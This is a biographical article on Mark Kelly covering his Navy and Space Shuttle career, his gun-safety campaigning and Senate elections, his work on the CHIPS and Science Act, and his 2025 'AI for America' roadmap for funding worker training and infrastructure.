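# Mark Kelly: Navy pilot, NASA astronaut and US Senator from Arizona

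## Navy pilot and Space Shuttle commander, 1986–2011

Mark Kelly, a Democrat, is the senior United States senator from Arizona and took his seat in December 2020. Before entering politics, he spent 25 years as a naval officer, the last 15 at NASA, and flew on the Space Shuttle four times. He has since drawn on that experience to argue for safeguards on artificial intelligence.

### Navy service

Kelly and his identical twin brother Scott, who also became an astronaut, grew up in West Orange, New Jersey, the sons of two police officers. According to Mark Kelly's official NASA biography, *Mark E. Kelly (Captain, USN)*, he graduated with highest honors in 1986 from the United States Merchant Marine Academy, where he studied marine engineering and nautical science. People sometimes mistakenly describe him as a graduate of the US Naval Academy. The Merchant Marine Academy trains officers for civilian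 ships, but its graduates can take a commission in the armed forces, and Kelly took one in the Navy in June 1986.

Kelly qualified as a naval aviator in December 1987 and trained on the A-6E Intruder, an attack aircraft. At the time, the Navy divided most of its carrier jets into fighters, which shot down other aircraft, and attack aircraft, which bombed targets on land and at sea. The Intruder's crew, a pilot and a bombardier-navigator who operated the radar, could bomb a defended target and find their way back to the ship at night or in bad weather.

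The Navy sent Kelly to Attack Squadron 115 (VA-115) in Atsugi, Japan, and he deployed twice to the Persian Gulf on the aircraft carrier USS Midway. He flew all 39 of his combat missions on the second deployment, during Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. According to *Astronaut Biography*, a 2008 version of his NASA biography, he then did 15 months of graduate work in Monterey, California. He attended the US Naval Test Pilot School from June 1993 to June 1994 and received a master's degree in aeronautical engineering from the Naval Postgraduate School in 1994.

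Kelly was a test pilot at Patuxent River, Maryland, in a carrier suitability department, which tested how well aircraft handled catapult launches and landings stopped by a cable. He flew the A-6E, the EA-6B and the F-18 there, and had returned to the test pilot school as an instructor when NASA selected him in April 1996. By 2011 he had logged more than 5,000 hours in more than 50 different aircraft and made over 375 carrier landings.

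### The pilot's seat

Kelly reported to the Johnson Space Center in Houston in August 1996 as part of an astronaut class of 44, the largest NASA had ever taken. He first flew in space five years later. NASA labeled each shuttle mission with a number after the letters STS, for Space Transportation System, the program's official name. The numbers do not always follow launch order.

Despite the title, a shuttle's pilot was second in command. The commander was responsible for the whole mission, flew the last stretch of the approach to the International Space Station by hand, docked, and landed the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew). The pilot managed the orbiter's systems and gave the commander navigation data during the approach. Kelly was the pilot on STS-121, his second flight, and also had the controls for the departure from the station. NASA's *STS-121 Press Kit* (2006) describes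 the departure as essentially the docking in reverse, with Kelly at the rear windows of the flight deck, carefully flying the shuttle out through a tight corridor.

Endeavour flew STS-108 from 5 to 17 December 2001 to resupply the station and exchange its three-person crew. The shuttle carried more than three tons of equipment and supplies in Raffaello, a pressurized cargo container, which Kelly and his crewmate Linda Godwin lifted from the payload bay and attached to the station with the shuttle's robotic arm. Astronauts made one spacewalk, to wrap thermal blankets around the joints that turn the solar arrays. Mission managers then extended the flight so that the crew could help with repairs, including work on a treadmill and a failed air-conditioner compressor. The mission lasted 11 days, 19 hours and 36 minutes.

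### STS-121: testing the heat shield

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, including three from Kelly's astronaut class. The shuttle broke up because hot gas entered its left wing through a hole in the leading edge, made during launch by a piece of insulating foam that came off the external tank. The foam, about an inch thick on average, kept the tank's liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen cold and stopped ice from forming on the outside.

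The accident had shown that foam shed by the tank could wreck an orbiter, and that a crew could spend a whole mission in a fatally damaged one without knowing it. Even if they found out, they had no way to repair it. Spaceflight Now reported that the investigation board told NASA to provide a way of getting high-resolution pictures of the wings' leading edges and the shuttle's underside while it was still in space.

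Foam still came off the external tank on STS-114 in July 2005, the first shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster. One piece, about 36 inches long and 11 inches wide, broke away 127 seconds after liftoff but missed the orbiter. Kelly's crew was on standby to launch on Atlantis and rescue Discovery's crew if their shuttle could not return safely.

For STS-121, NASA removed the part of the insulation that had failed, two long wedges of foam weighing 37 pounds together. The wedges were meant to shield cables and pressure lines from the airflow, but tests indicated that these would hold steady without them. NASA did not change the 34 smaller foam ramps over the tank's metal brackets, even though three of them had lost foam on STS-114. It reasoned that a redesign without thorough testing might add uncertainty instead of removing risk. PBS (2006) reported that NASA's top safety official and its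 chief engineer both said in June that the shuttle should not fly until the agency made more fixes to the tank's foam. Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, decided to launch anyway.

Discovery lifted off on 4 July 2006, after bad weather had stopped two attempts, with Steven Lindsey as commander and Kelly as pilot. The main inspection tool was a 50-foot boom, which engineers had built from two spare sections of shuttle arm. The shuttle's arm held one end of the boom, and the other end carried two laser instruments, a television camera and a digital camera, new on this flight, that could detect minute damage. On the second day the crew surveyed the nose cap and the leading edges of the wings, which are made of reinforced carbon-carbon to withstand the worst of the heat. The lasers had to stay within 10 feet of the surface without the boom touching it, so the arm ran each sweep automatically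 while astronauts watched. They took manual control only to move the arm to the start of the next sweep. NASA set aside about seven hours for the survey.

The underside, which is covered in silica tiles, needed another method. On the third day, Discovery stopped about 600 feet below the station and did a backflip at three quarters of a degree per second so that the station's crew could photograph it through long lenses. The better of the two lenses could resolve details an inch across. Lindsey flew the maneuver, and the plan was for Kelly to tell the photographers when it was starting. Near the end of the mission, the shuttle crew inspected the wings and nose again with the boom, in case a micrometeoroid had struck them after the first survey.

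The spacewalks by Piers Sellers and Michael Fossum addressed how to repair damage once it was found. Kelly directed them from inside. On the first, the two men tested whether the inspection boom could also serve as a work platform for reaching the bottom of the orbiter, since a person at the end of such a long arm might make it sway. Sellers rode it alone, then with Fossum. They leaned back, reached for tools and simulated a repair while a sensor under the foot restraint recorded the loads.

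The third spacewalk tested a sealant called NOAX, a polymer full of carbon-silicon carbide powder. NASA estimated that a crack two inches long and two hundredths of an inch wide could lead to disaster at some points on the wing, and NOAX was meant to seal such cracks up to about four inches long. The astronauts squeezed it from a caulk gun onto deliberately damaged samples in the payload bay and worked it in with a spatula. Temperature was the difficulty, because NOAX performed best when the sample was between 35 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit and cooling. NASA therefore scheduled the test for the night side of each orbit. In an interview quoted by Harwood (2006) in *Astronaut*, Sellers called it "a kind of a careful, meticulous lab experiment" and said Kelly would coach them through getting the material to the right temperature. On the day, they had to begin with a lower-priority sample because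 one of the more important ones was a few degrees out of range, according to the running log at Spaceflight Now.

NOAX could not close a large hole, so it would not have helped Columbia. It was a remedy for the lesser damage that small pieces of foam from the redesigned tank were most likely to cause, and the crew did not need it on this flight. AviationPros' *Shuttle Astronauts Confident on Safety* (2006), an Associated Press story, reported on 11 July that the inspections had found virtually no damage from foam. NASA had asked for extra pictures of six areas and then cleared them all. The final laser scans found no micrometeoroid impacts.

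The shuttle crew also delivered more than 28,000 pounds of supplies and equipment, repaired the rail car that carries the station's robotic arm along its main truss, and left the German astronaut Thomas Reiter on the station, which brought the station's crew back up to three for the first time since 2003. The mission lasted 12 days, 18 hours and 37 minutes.

In September 2005, Kelly said the shuttle was "much more risky than even flying airplanes in combat" (Bergin, 2005, *STS-121*). He had done both, and the shuttle's record gives his comparison some support, since everyone on board had died on two of the 114 flights up to then. He said he accepted the risk because a space program's inventions benefit society.

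Kelly was slightly more hopeful in 2006. Speaking from orbit on 11 July, he told the Associated Press that the crew thought shuttle flights had become a little less risky, and that NASA had made "some pretty big strides" in keeping foam on the tank. In another interview during the flight, he said that the shuttle's moving parts worked close to the limit of what engineers could build. He thought the changes to the tank had reduced some of the risk and probably lowered the total a little, but that spaceflight was still risky. According to *Meet the STS-121 Crew*, he had earlier told his two children that Columbia's problems "have been fixed". His more cautious claim from orbit seems better, because a single clean launch could not prove that the foam would stay on, particularly with the 34 small ramps unchanged, and work on the tank's insulation did not make the engines any safer.

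### In command

Kelly commanded his next flight, STS-124, aboard Discovery from 31 May to 14 June 2008. Before the launch, he said he was a little surprised by how much more the job involved. As pilot he had to master his own tasks, but as commander he also had to worry about everyone else's training and the success and safety of the whole mission.

Discovery carried the second of three shuttle loads of parts for Kibo, Japan's laboratory on the station. The load included the laboratory's robotic arm and its pressurized module, which became the largest habitable room on the station. Discovery also brought a part for the station's only toilet, which had been malfunctioning for a week. NASA calls the toilet part "perhaps the most important part they delivered". The flight took 13 days and 18 hours.

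STS-134, from 16 May to 1 June 2011, was the last flight of Endeavour and the second-to-last of the shuttle program. Kelly and his five crewmates delivered the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a detector of about 15,000 pounds that records cosmic particles from outside the space station. Physicists use it to look for signs of antimatter and dark matter. The mission lasted 15 days, 17 hours and 38 minutes and was Kelly's longest.

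| Mission | Year | Kelly's role | Main purpose | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-108 | 2001 | Pilot | Station supplies and crew exchange | 11 d 19 h 36 min |
| STS-121 | 2006 | Pilot | Heat-shield tests, supplies, third resident | 12 d 18 h 37 min |
| STS-124 | 2008 | Commander | Kibo laboratory module | 13 d 18 h 13 min |
| STS-134 | 2011 | Commander | Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer | 15 d 17 h 38 min |

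Kelly's four flights total 54 days and about two hours. By 2009 he had flown only three times, for a little more than 38 days, so the total of "over 54 days" that some pages give for that year is wrong. It includes his fourth flight, STS-134.

Kelly nearly missed that last flight. On 8 January 2011, about three months before the planned launch, a gunman in Tucson shot and critically wounded his wife, Representative Gabrielle Giffords. Kelly went on leave to be with her. Five days later, NASA named Frederick Sturckow, a veteran of four shuttle flights, to replace him in training so that the rest of the crew would not fall behind. *Backup commander replaces Kelly in near-term training* (Harwood, 2011) reported that Kelly endorsed the arrangement and formally remained the commander. It was not yet clear whether he would fly.

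Kelly at first expected that he would not be able to command STS-134. On 4 February he told reporters that his wife's rapid progress had changed his mind, according to *Mark Kelly to remain STS-134 commander* (2011). By then she was in rehabilitation at a hospital in Houston, where he trained. NASA announced the same day that he would keep the command. The crew had already been preparing for more than 18 months. Peggy Whitson, the chief of the Astronaut Office, cited his experience as the reason for the decision, calling him "a veteran shuttle commander" who "knows well the demands of the job" in the announcement, reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA Astronaut Mark Kelly Resumes Training For STS-134 Mission*. Giffords traveled to Florida for the launch, her first trip since the move to Houston.

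On 21 June 2011, less than three weeks after landing, Kelly announced that he would leave NASA and the Navy, and gave his wife's recovery as a reason. He was a 47-year-old captain. His retirement took effect on 1 October.

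## Gun-safety campaigning and two Senate elections, 2011–2022

Kelly had never run for office when he left NASA and the Navy in October 2011. The shooting that January, which had nearly kept him from his last shuttle flight, drew him into politics. Giffords, a Democrat, was meeting constituents outside a supermarket when the gunman opened fire. He shot 19 people, six of whom died. Giffords survived a bullet through the head, but it paralyzed her right arm, and she lost part of her sight and most of her speech. She resigned from Congress a year later.

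### Americans for Responsible Solutions

In December 2012 another gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Giffords and Kelly launched a campaign group, Americans for Responsible Solutions, on 8 January 2013, two years to the day after the Tucson shooting. In the article announcing the group, they blamed Congress's inaction on the gun lobby, which they said had used money and the threat of electoral defeat to frighten legislators (Giffords and Kelly, 2013). They proposed to match the lobby's reach and resources.

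The couple registered the group as a super PAC on the day of the launch, according to *The New Pack of PACs*. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums to influence elections, as long as it spends them independently of the candidates. In the first election cycle, Kelly aimed to spend as much as the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights organization, had spent in 2012.

In the 2014 elections the group spent about $8 million for or against 20 candidates. It spent about $4.9 million opposing Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats, but also $860,000 supporting Republicans. The largest share went to the race for Giffords's old House seat, where her former aide Ron Barber narrowly lost to Martha McSally, the Republican Kelly would run against six years later.

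Kelly set out the group's demands to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 30 January 2013. The first was for background checks on private sales, because federal law required checks only when the seller was a licensed dealer. Kelly (2013), in *Testimony of CAPT Mark E Kelly USN (Ret.)*, said that up to 40 percent of gun transfers took place without a check and that 80 percent of criminals reported getting their weapons that way, but he gave no source for either number. He also wanted states and federal agencies to hand over the records that the checks depend on, and a federal law against gun trafficking.

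Kelly also demanded that Congress lift its limits on public health research into gun violence. He said that as "a fighter pilot and astronaut" he had seen what data could do, and that nobody could have built the space station without it. (He flew attack aircraft in combat.) He was more tentative on assault weapons and high-capacity magazines, asking for "a careful and civil conversation" about where to draw the line.

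The Tucson shooting supported a limit on magazine size more strongly than it supported background checks on private sales or better record-keeping. The gunman had bought his pistol in a shop and passed a federal background check, so a rule covering private sales would not have stopped him. Better records might not have either. Arizona had failed to submit more than 121,000 records of disqualifying mental illness, but he was not in them, because no court had ruled on his condition. Kelly told the committee all this and said no single law could have prevented the attack. The gunman's magazine held 33 rounds, which he fired in 15 seconds, and bystanders overpowered him when he fumbled the reload. Kelly pointed out that the bullet that hit nine-year-old Christina-Taylor Green was the thirteenth or later.

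### The vote of April 2013

On 17 April 2013, the Senate voted on a background-check proposal from Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican. It received 54 votes to 46, six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, supported the proposal but voted no so that he could bring it back later. MPR News' *Gun control loses* (2013) named four other Democrats who voted against it. Only four Republicans voted for it, including John McCain of Arizona, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013). Arizona's other senator, Jeff Flake, whom Kelly had congratulated on his new job at the start of his testimony, voted against it.

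Kelly had said two weeks earlier that any bill without a universal background check would be a mistake. The checks in Manchin and Toomey's measure were not universal. They covered sales at gun shows and on the internet but, as The Washington Times (2013) reported, not private sales made in person. The group nevertheless treated the vote as a test of candidates. In 2016 it spent $2.6 million in New Hampshire to defeat Senator Kelly Ayotte, a Republican who had voted no, and she lost. Giffords (2017) described her vote as a "vote against universal background checks", which overstates what the measure would have required. The group also endorsed Toomey and another Republican supporter of the measure, Mark Kirk of Illinois.

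### The argument over universal checks

Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's executive vice president, testified at the same hearing as Kelly and said that "background checks will never be universal because criminals will never submit to them" (Talking Points Memo, *NRA’s LaPierre*). NRA-ILA (2019), the NRA's lobbying arm, later cited in support Justice Department studies which found that criminals usually get their guns from relatives, associates, the black market or theft. This finding looks a lot like Kelly's 80 percent figure. Kelly took guns changing hands without a check as evidence of how big the gap in the law was, while the NRA took them as evidence that the people involved would ignore a new law as well.

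Both sides can be partly right. A thief or black-market dealer will not run a background check, and a cousin who knows what the gun is for probably won't either. The rule would mostly work through law-abiding owners who sell to strangers, since they have no reason to refuse. Its effect therefore depends mainly on how many criminals buy from such owners, which neither side's figures settle.

Enforcement is a harder problem for the campaign. Private gun owners do not have to identify themselves to the government, so the police often cannot tell whether a gun has changed hands, let alone whether anyone ran a check. NRA-ILA therefore argued that universal checks would be unenforceable without a national registry of firearms, which the NRA opposes. Many gun owners fear that a registry would be a step toward confiscation. Manchin and Toomey tried to address that fear by including a ban on any federal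 registry in their amendment, but the ban did not make the checks easier to enforce. Some opponents objected regardless of these details. In his office's *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013), Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, said that the proposal fell short of his standard for protecting the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

Kelly and his wife replied as gun owners who kept two guns in a safe at home. They said they would never give up their guns and did not want to take anyone else's. They argued that the right to own a gun did not extend to criminals, terrorists or the mentally ill, and that the problem's many causes were no excuse for doing nothing. Their reply addressed the fear of confiscation better than the point about enforcement.

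Kelly also rejected LaPierre's best-known claim, that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one. An armed bystander in Tucson had come out of a nearby store, and Kelly said in an interview reported by WTVR (2013) that the bystander nearly shot one of the men who had brought the gunman down.

### From lobbying group to legislation

Americans for Responsible Solutions merged with the Law Center to Prevent Gun Violence in March 2016. Lawyers had founded the center after a 1993 massacre at a San Francisco office building, and it drafted gun laws and defended them in court. The merger added legal expertise to the campaign's money and lobbying. By then, states had passed 125 new gun laws since 2013, according to Giffords' *Americans for Responsible Solutions and the Law Center to Prevent Gun Violence* (2016), though the group did not estimate how many would have passed without it.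 The combined organization took the name Giffords in October 2017, though some accounts wrongly date the change to the merger.

Congress passed no major gun law until 2022. In May of that year, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Kelly, by then a senator, was one of 20 senators from both parties who agreed on the outline of a bill. *Kelly, Bipartisan Group of Senators Announce Agreement*, published by his office, contains the outline. Chris Murphy, John Cornyn, Thom Tillis and Kyrsten Sinema, Kelly's fellow Democrat from Arizona, led the talks. The Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 votes to 33 on 23 June, with Kelly and 15 Republicans in favor, and President Biden signed it two days later.

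| Kelly's request in January 2013 | The Act of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Background checks on private sales | No universal rule, but more people who sell guns regularly need a license and must run checks |
| Fuller records for the checks | A search of juvenile and mental health records for buyers under 21, expiring in 2032 |
| An end to limits on gun research | Nothing |
| A federal gun-trafficking law | New crimes of trafficking and of buying for someone barred from owning a gun, with up to 15 years in prison, or 25 in the worst cases |
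| A discussion of where to draw the line on assault weapons and large magazines | No new limits on either |

The trafficking law was the only item on the list that Kelly got largely intact. The Act came closest to his main demand by changing who counts as a dealer, which would probably bring many more sales under background checks, according to The Trace (2022). It also gave the authorities up to ten days, instead of three, to complete checks on buyers under 21. The longer period would not have applied to the Tucson gunman, who was 22.

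The Act went beyond the 2013 list by offering states $750 million for crisis programs, including "red flag" laws, which let a judge order the temporary removal of guns from someone dangerous. It also extended the gun ban for domestic abusers to people who had dated their victims without living with them, although a first offender could regain the right to buy guns after five years. Deccan Herald put the total cost at $13.2 billion and reported that Democrats had dropped their broader proposals to win Republican votes.

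The NRA and the firearms industry's trade association opposed even this reduced version, according to Giffords' *Coming Together to Save Lives* (2022), which welcomed it. Kelly also welcomed it, telling Garcia (2022), in *Lawmakers touched by gun violence celebrate bipartisan bill*, "This is gonna save people's lives." In the first months, the new checks blocked sales to 119 buyers under 21, though some of them may have found a gun elsewhere.

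### Balloons, rockets and paid speeches

Kelly continued to work in spaceflight while he campaigned. In March 2012, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX named him to an independent panel advising it on the safety of human spaceflight. He also co-founded World View, a Tucson company that flies balloons to the edge of space. In 2013 he became its director of flight crew operations, working on the design of its craft and the procedures for flying them.

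The Chinese technology company Tencent invested millions of dollars in World View between 2013 and 2016, and Republicans used the investment against Kelly when he ran for the Senate. He had left World View in 2019, before his campaign began, but kept a stake. As of 2021 he held more than $100,000 of its stock in a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without consulting their owner. A blind trust stops a senator from trading on what he learns in office, but Kelly still knows he put the shares there, so the stock is a fairer subject for questions than an investment made before he was a candidate.

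His paid speeches drew criticism too. From 2011 to 2016 he spoke in the United States and China on behalf of Shaklee, which sells nutritional supplements through multi-level marketing, in which distributors also earn money from the sales of people they recruit. His other clients included Goldman Sachs, the Mortgage Bankers Association and the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. The fees were at odds with his later promise to take no campaign money from corporate political action committees. He technically kept that promise but accepted hundreds of thousands of dollars from individual corporate executives and lobbyists.

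### The special election of 2020

McCain died on 25 August 2018, with more than four years of his Senate term left. Arizona law required the governor, Doug Ducey, to appoint another Republican to the seat until voters could elect someone to finish the term. Ducey first appointed Jon Kyl, a former senator, who stayed until the end of the year. He then appointed McSally, who had just lost the race for Arizona's other Senate seat to Sinema. The special election in November 2020 was for the last two years of McCain's term.

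Kelly announced his candidacy in February 2019 and had no serious opponent for the Democratic nomination. He ran as a moderate who would work with Republicans. On health care, a central issue, he wanted to add a public insurance option to the Affordable Care Act and opposed Medicare for All, the left's plan for a single government insurer. He also declined to support the Green New Deal. The main gun-control groups endorsed him, while President Trump and the astronaut Buzz Aldrin were among those who backed McSally. Kelly raised considerably more money than she did. Technology came up mostly in connection with Tencent, and that argument was really about China.

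Kelly won by 1,716,467 votes to 1,637,661, or 51.16 percent to 48.81. The margin was about half his average lead in the polls, but far wider than Biden's 0.3 points in Arizona on the same day. No Democrat had won the seat since 1962. Because he was finishing someone else's term, he took his seat on 2 December, two days after the state certified the result, instead of waiting for the new Congress in January.

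### Re-election in 2022

The full term came up for election two years later. Kelly's opponent was Blake Masters, a venture capitalist who had run the investor Peter Thiel's foundation. Thiel and Trump both endorsed him. Kelly led in fundraising until the final weeks, when Republican-aligned groups began to spend heavily for Masters. A week before the vote, the Libertarian candidate, Marc Victor, dropped out and endorsed Masters.

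Abortion, the border and the cost of living dominated the race. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in June, and Kelly wanted Congress to restore it by law. He distanced himself somewhat from Biden on the other two issues, criticizing the president's handling of the border and calling for more oil drilling as gasoline prices rose. Still, he had voted with Biden's stated position 94.5 percent of the time. Garcia wrote in June that Kelly would both campaign on his new gun law and have to defend it.

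Kelly won by 125,719 votes, with 51.39 percent to Masters's 46.51. His margin was larger than in his first election, and his win and a Democratic victory in Nevada kept the Senate under Democratic control. Technology policy was a bigger issue than in 2020, but mainly because of jobs. Kelly had helped negotiate that summer's CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories like those being built around Phoenix. Artificial intelligence was not a significant issue in either campaign.

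## Senate committees and the AI for America roadmap, 2020–2025

Kelly became involved in artificial intelligence through his work on microchips and electricity, both of which AI developers need in large quantities. His committee seats gave him a say over energy, water, and how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use new technology.

### Committee seats

Kelly joined five committees in early 2021, which his office listed in *Senator Kelly Will Continue Arizona’s Legacy of Service*. In October 2023 he took the Intelligence Committee seat of the late Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, as KYMA reported in *Democrats have chosen three senators to fill Dianne Feinstein’s committee seats* (2023). The Senate made the change on 17 October through *S. Res. 411* (2023), which no longer lists him on Energy and Natural Resources. He kept his other seats in the Congress that began in January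 2025, according to *Senate Resolution 17* (2025) in the Congressional Record.

| Committee | Kelly's service | Connection with AI, chips, energy or water |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | Since early 2021 | Military technology, including AI |
| Environment and Public Works | Since early 2021 | Air pollution, nuclear safety, water |
| Energy and Natural Resources | Early 2021 to October 2023 | Energy supply, national laboratories |
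| Intelligence | Since October 2023 | The agencies' purchase and use of AI |
| Joint Economic | Since early 2021 | Studies the economy but cannot send bills to the floor |
| Aging | Since early 2021 | No direct one |

On the Armed Services Committee, Kelly first chaired the subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. His office's announcement, *Senator Kelly Named Chair of Armed Services Subcommittee*, quotes him on the need to develop and test new technologies to keep an advantage over adversaries. In February 2023 he became chair of the Airland subcommittee, which oversees Army and Air Force planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SASC Reveals Members, Chairs of Its 7 Subcommittees*. After Republicans won the Senate in 2024, he became the Airland subcommittee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. On the Environment and Public Works Committee,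 he is ranking member of the subcommittee on clean air, climate and nuclear safety and sits on the water subcommittee. Breaking Defense (2025) also lists him as ranking member of the Aging and Joint Economic committees, but the Senate's resolution gives those positions to Kirsten Gillibrand and Maggie Hassan.

Kelly's AI plan would need action from three Senate committees on which he does not sit: Finance, which writes tax law; Commerce, which handles most technology bills; and the committee responsible for job training.

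### The CHIPS and Science Act

The 2021 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, created incentives for building chip factories in the United States but did not fund them. Kelly voted for those incentives, according to his office's *Senator Kelly Leads Bipartisan Passage of $52 Billion Investment*, and then worked on funding them with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. In *Kelly Speaks on Importance of His Microchip Manufacturing Plan*, published by his office, he said the three had negotiated a $52 billion deal.

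The Senate passed that deal in June 2021 as part of a larger bill on competition with China. Party leaders later put Kelly on the conference committee, the group of senators and representatives reconciling the two chambers' versions, as his office announced in *Kelly Named to Bipartisan Conference Committee*. Negotiators were still arguing over other parts of the bill in July 2022 when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, brought the chip and science sections to a separate vote. President Biden signed them into law in August.

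Kelly helped to win the money for CHIPS Act programs that others had started. He also wrote some of the law's smaller provisions, including one that opened the grants to companies supplying chipmakers with materials and equipment. His office's *Summary of CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) claims a larger role for him, describing him first as "one of the chief negotiators" and then as "the lead negotiator" of the $52 billion. It also refers to "Kelly's Endless Frontiers Act", the bill behind the science half of the law. Schumer told the Senate that he and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had drafted the first version of that bill after a conversation in 2019, before Kelly was a senator. In the same speech, printed in the Congressional Record under *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), he credited Cornyn and Warner with the early push for chip incentives and called Kelly "a major advocate for getting these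 chip programs done".

Of the $52 billion, $39 billion was for grants and loans to manufacturers, $11 billion was for research, and $2 billion was for a network of university laboratories where researchers could build and test prototypes, including chips for the military. A separate tax credit covered 25 percent of investment in chip plants for four years. The law's science half authorized $20 billion for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, with AI among its subjects, and created an AI scholarship program tied to public service. Congress still has to provide the authorized money each year, so it is less certain than the chip grants were.

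CHIPS for America, the federal program that distributes the law's grants, put Arizona's share at up to $11.04 billion and estimated that the money would create 38,000 jobs there. The Arizona Commerce Authority lists $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and $400 million for Amkor, which packages and tests chips. These awards total almost $15 billion, but Intel's also pays for plants in other states. Subtracting the TSMC and Amkor awards from Arizona's share leaves about $4 billion for Intel in the state. When the government first announced Intel's award, then $8.5 billion, Kelly's office said in *Kelly Holds Video Press Call on Intel’s $8.5B CHIPS Act Award Announcement* that it would create 3,000 manufacturing and 6,000 construction jobs in Arizona.

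It is harder to say how much of this the Act caused. TSMC started building its first Phoenix factory in 2021, the year before Biden signed the law, although it may well have expected a subsidy. The expansion is better evidence, because TSMC raised its planned investment from $40 billion to $65 billion and added a third factory when the government announced its award, as Fronteras Desk reported in *TSMC gets $6.6 billion to expand leading-edge microchip facilities in Arizona*. Arizona State University also won one of the research centers. The university's president, Michael Crow, said the opportunity would not exist without Kelly and Sinema, according to the Gila Herald.

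Kelly then tried to get the factories built faster. Federal money can trigger an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act, and he and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wanted to shorten those reviews for chip projects. House negotiators removed their language from the annual defense bill at the last moment, and Axios (2024) reported that Kelly blamed House Democrats in particular. He spent the last days before the House voted on the measure calling Democrats there to ask for their support. It passed 257 to 125, with fewer than half the Democrats in favor, according to the Gila Herald's *Sens. Mark Kelly and Ted Cruz join forces to cut red tape*. It became law in October 2024.

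AI was a minor part of this work, mostly as a source of demand for chips. When Nvidia and AMD decided to have AI chips made and tested in Arizona, Kelly presented the decision as earlier gains from the CHIPS Act leading to new ones, in his office's *Kelly, Gallego, Hobbs, ACA on Arizona Leaping Ahead on AI and Supercomputing*. The Intelligence Committee dealt with AI more directly. One of its annual bills, which Kelly's office publicized, included guidelines for how the intelligence agencies buy and use AI.

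### The AI Horizon Fund

On 17 September 2025 Kelly published *AI for America*, a white paper of about 20 pages, and presented it the same day at a conference in Washington. He told the audience that China would take the lead in AI if the United States did not have the right framework, according to Axios' *Mark Kelly*. He also cited the CHIPS and Science Act as an example of successful public investment in an industry, in remarks his office published as *Kelly Discusses his New AI for America Roadmap*. The CHIPS Act gave public money to companies, whereas Kelly wanted companies to pay for public programs.

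They would pay into a federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, which would spend the money on training workers and on energy and water systems. Kelly aimed it at the biggest "frontier" companies, those that develop the most capable AI models, though elsewhere in the paper he included big companies that only use AI. He suggested three ways to raise the money:

- a charge based on large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land
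- a share of the profits from digital advertising tools that run on AI
- a levy on windfall revenues from AI

Kelly called the list a starting point. He gave no rates, thresholds or revenue estimates for any of the options. He also proposed moving money out of federal programs that are no longer useful.

These options would affect different companies at different times. A charge on power and water would raise money as soon as a data center started running, even if its owner was losing money, and would roughly track the strain on local supplies. An advertising levy would fall on companies with large ad businesses, which are not always the ones with the best models. A windfall levy would raise nothing until companies made unusually large profits. In an article that Kelly's office excerpted in *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*, Puck News objected that few big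 technology companies apart from chipmakers like Nvidia were yet making a profit from AI. That undercuts Kelly's references to the industry's "enormous profits" and makes a windfall levy an unreliable source of early funding, but it doesn't weaken the case for charging for electricity and water.

Kelly wanted the fund to use mandatory spending, which continues under a standing law without a yearly appropriations vote. He argued that other AI plans rarely explained who would pay for them over the long term. A college is more likely to start a two-year course if it knows the money will still be there in the second year. But Congress would have fewer routine chances to stop funding something that did not work. Kelly asked for "clear accountability measures" and for protection from short-term political and business pressure, but he did not say what either would involve.

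Educators, workers, unions, experts and industry would guide the spending. Kelly did not specify who would appoint the fund's managers or who would decide if, say, unions wanted apprenticeships and AI companies wanted power lines. The companies' role is the most awkward because they would advise on spending that could benefit them directly.

### Training and unemployment insurance

Kelly's training proposals mostly expand existing programs, such as union apprenticeships, community college courses and the federal accounts that pay for an individual worker's training. He wanted Congress to require public job centers to offer courses in using AI. Training programs would share curricula and tests so that an employer in Georgia could trust a certificate from Arizona. His model for fast training was a ten-day course for semiconductor technicians at the community colleges around Phoenix. He also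 wanted training for jobs outside AI, and pointed to building energy infrastructure for data centers as another source of work.

Kelly proposed an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance for people who lose their jobs, to give them time to decide what to do next. He also wanted workers to get more advance notice. He acknowledged that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers displaced by imports, was underfunded and had too often failed them. Administrators of an AI version would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, which is difficult when a company simply stops replacing people who leave. Kelly did not address that problem or say how large the benefits would be, but he asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect better data on where companies use AI and which jobs appear or disappear, which would be a necessary first step.

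The roadmap's main figure for the scale of the problem is "12 million job transitions by 2030", taken from a 2023 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. Kelly later used what appears to be the same figure to describe unemployment, not job transitions. At the Brookings Institution in 2026, he said there were estimates that "we could wind up with 12 million unemployed people" by 2030 or a couple of years later, according to MeriTalk. He added that nobody knew whether it would happen, and did not name the source of the estimates.

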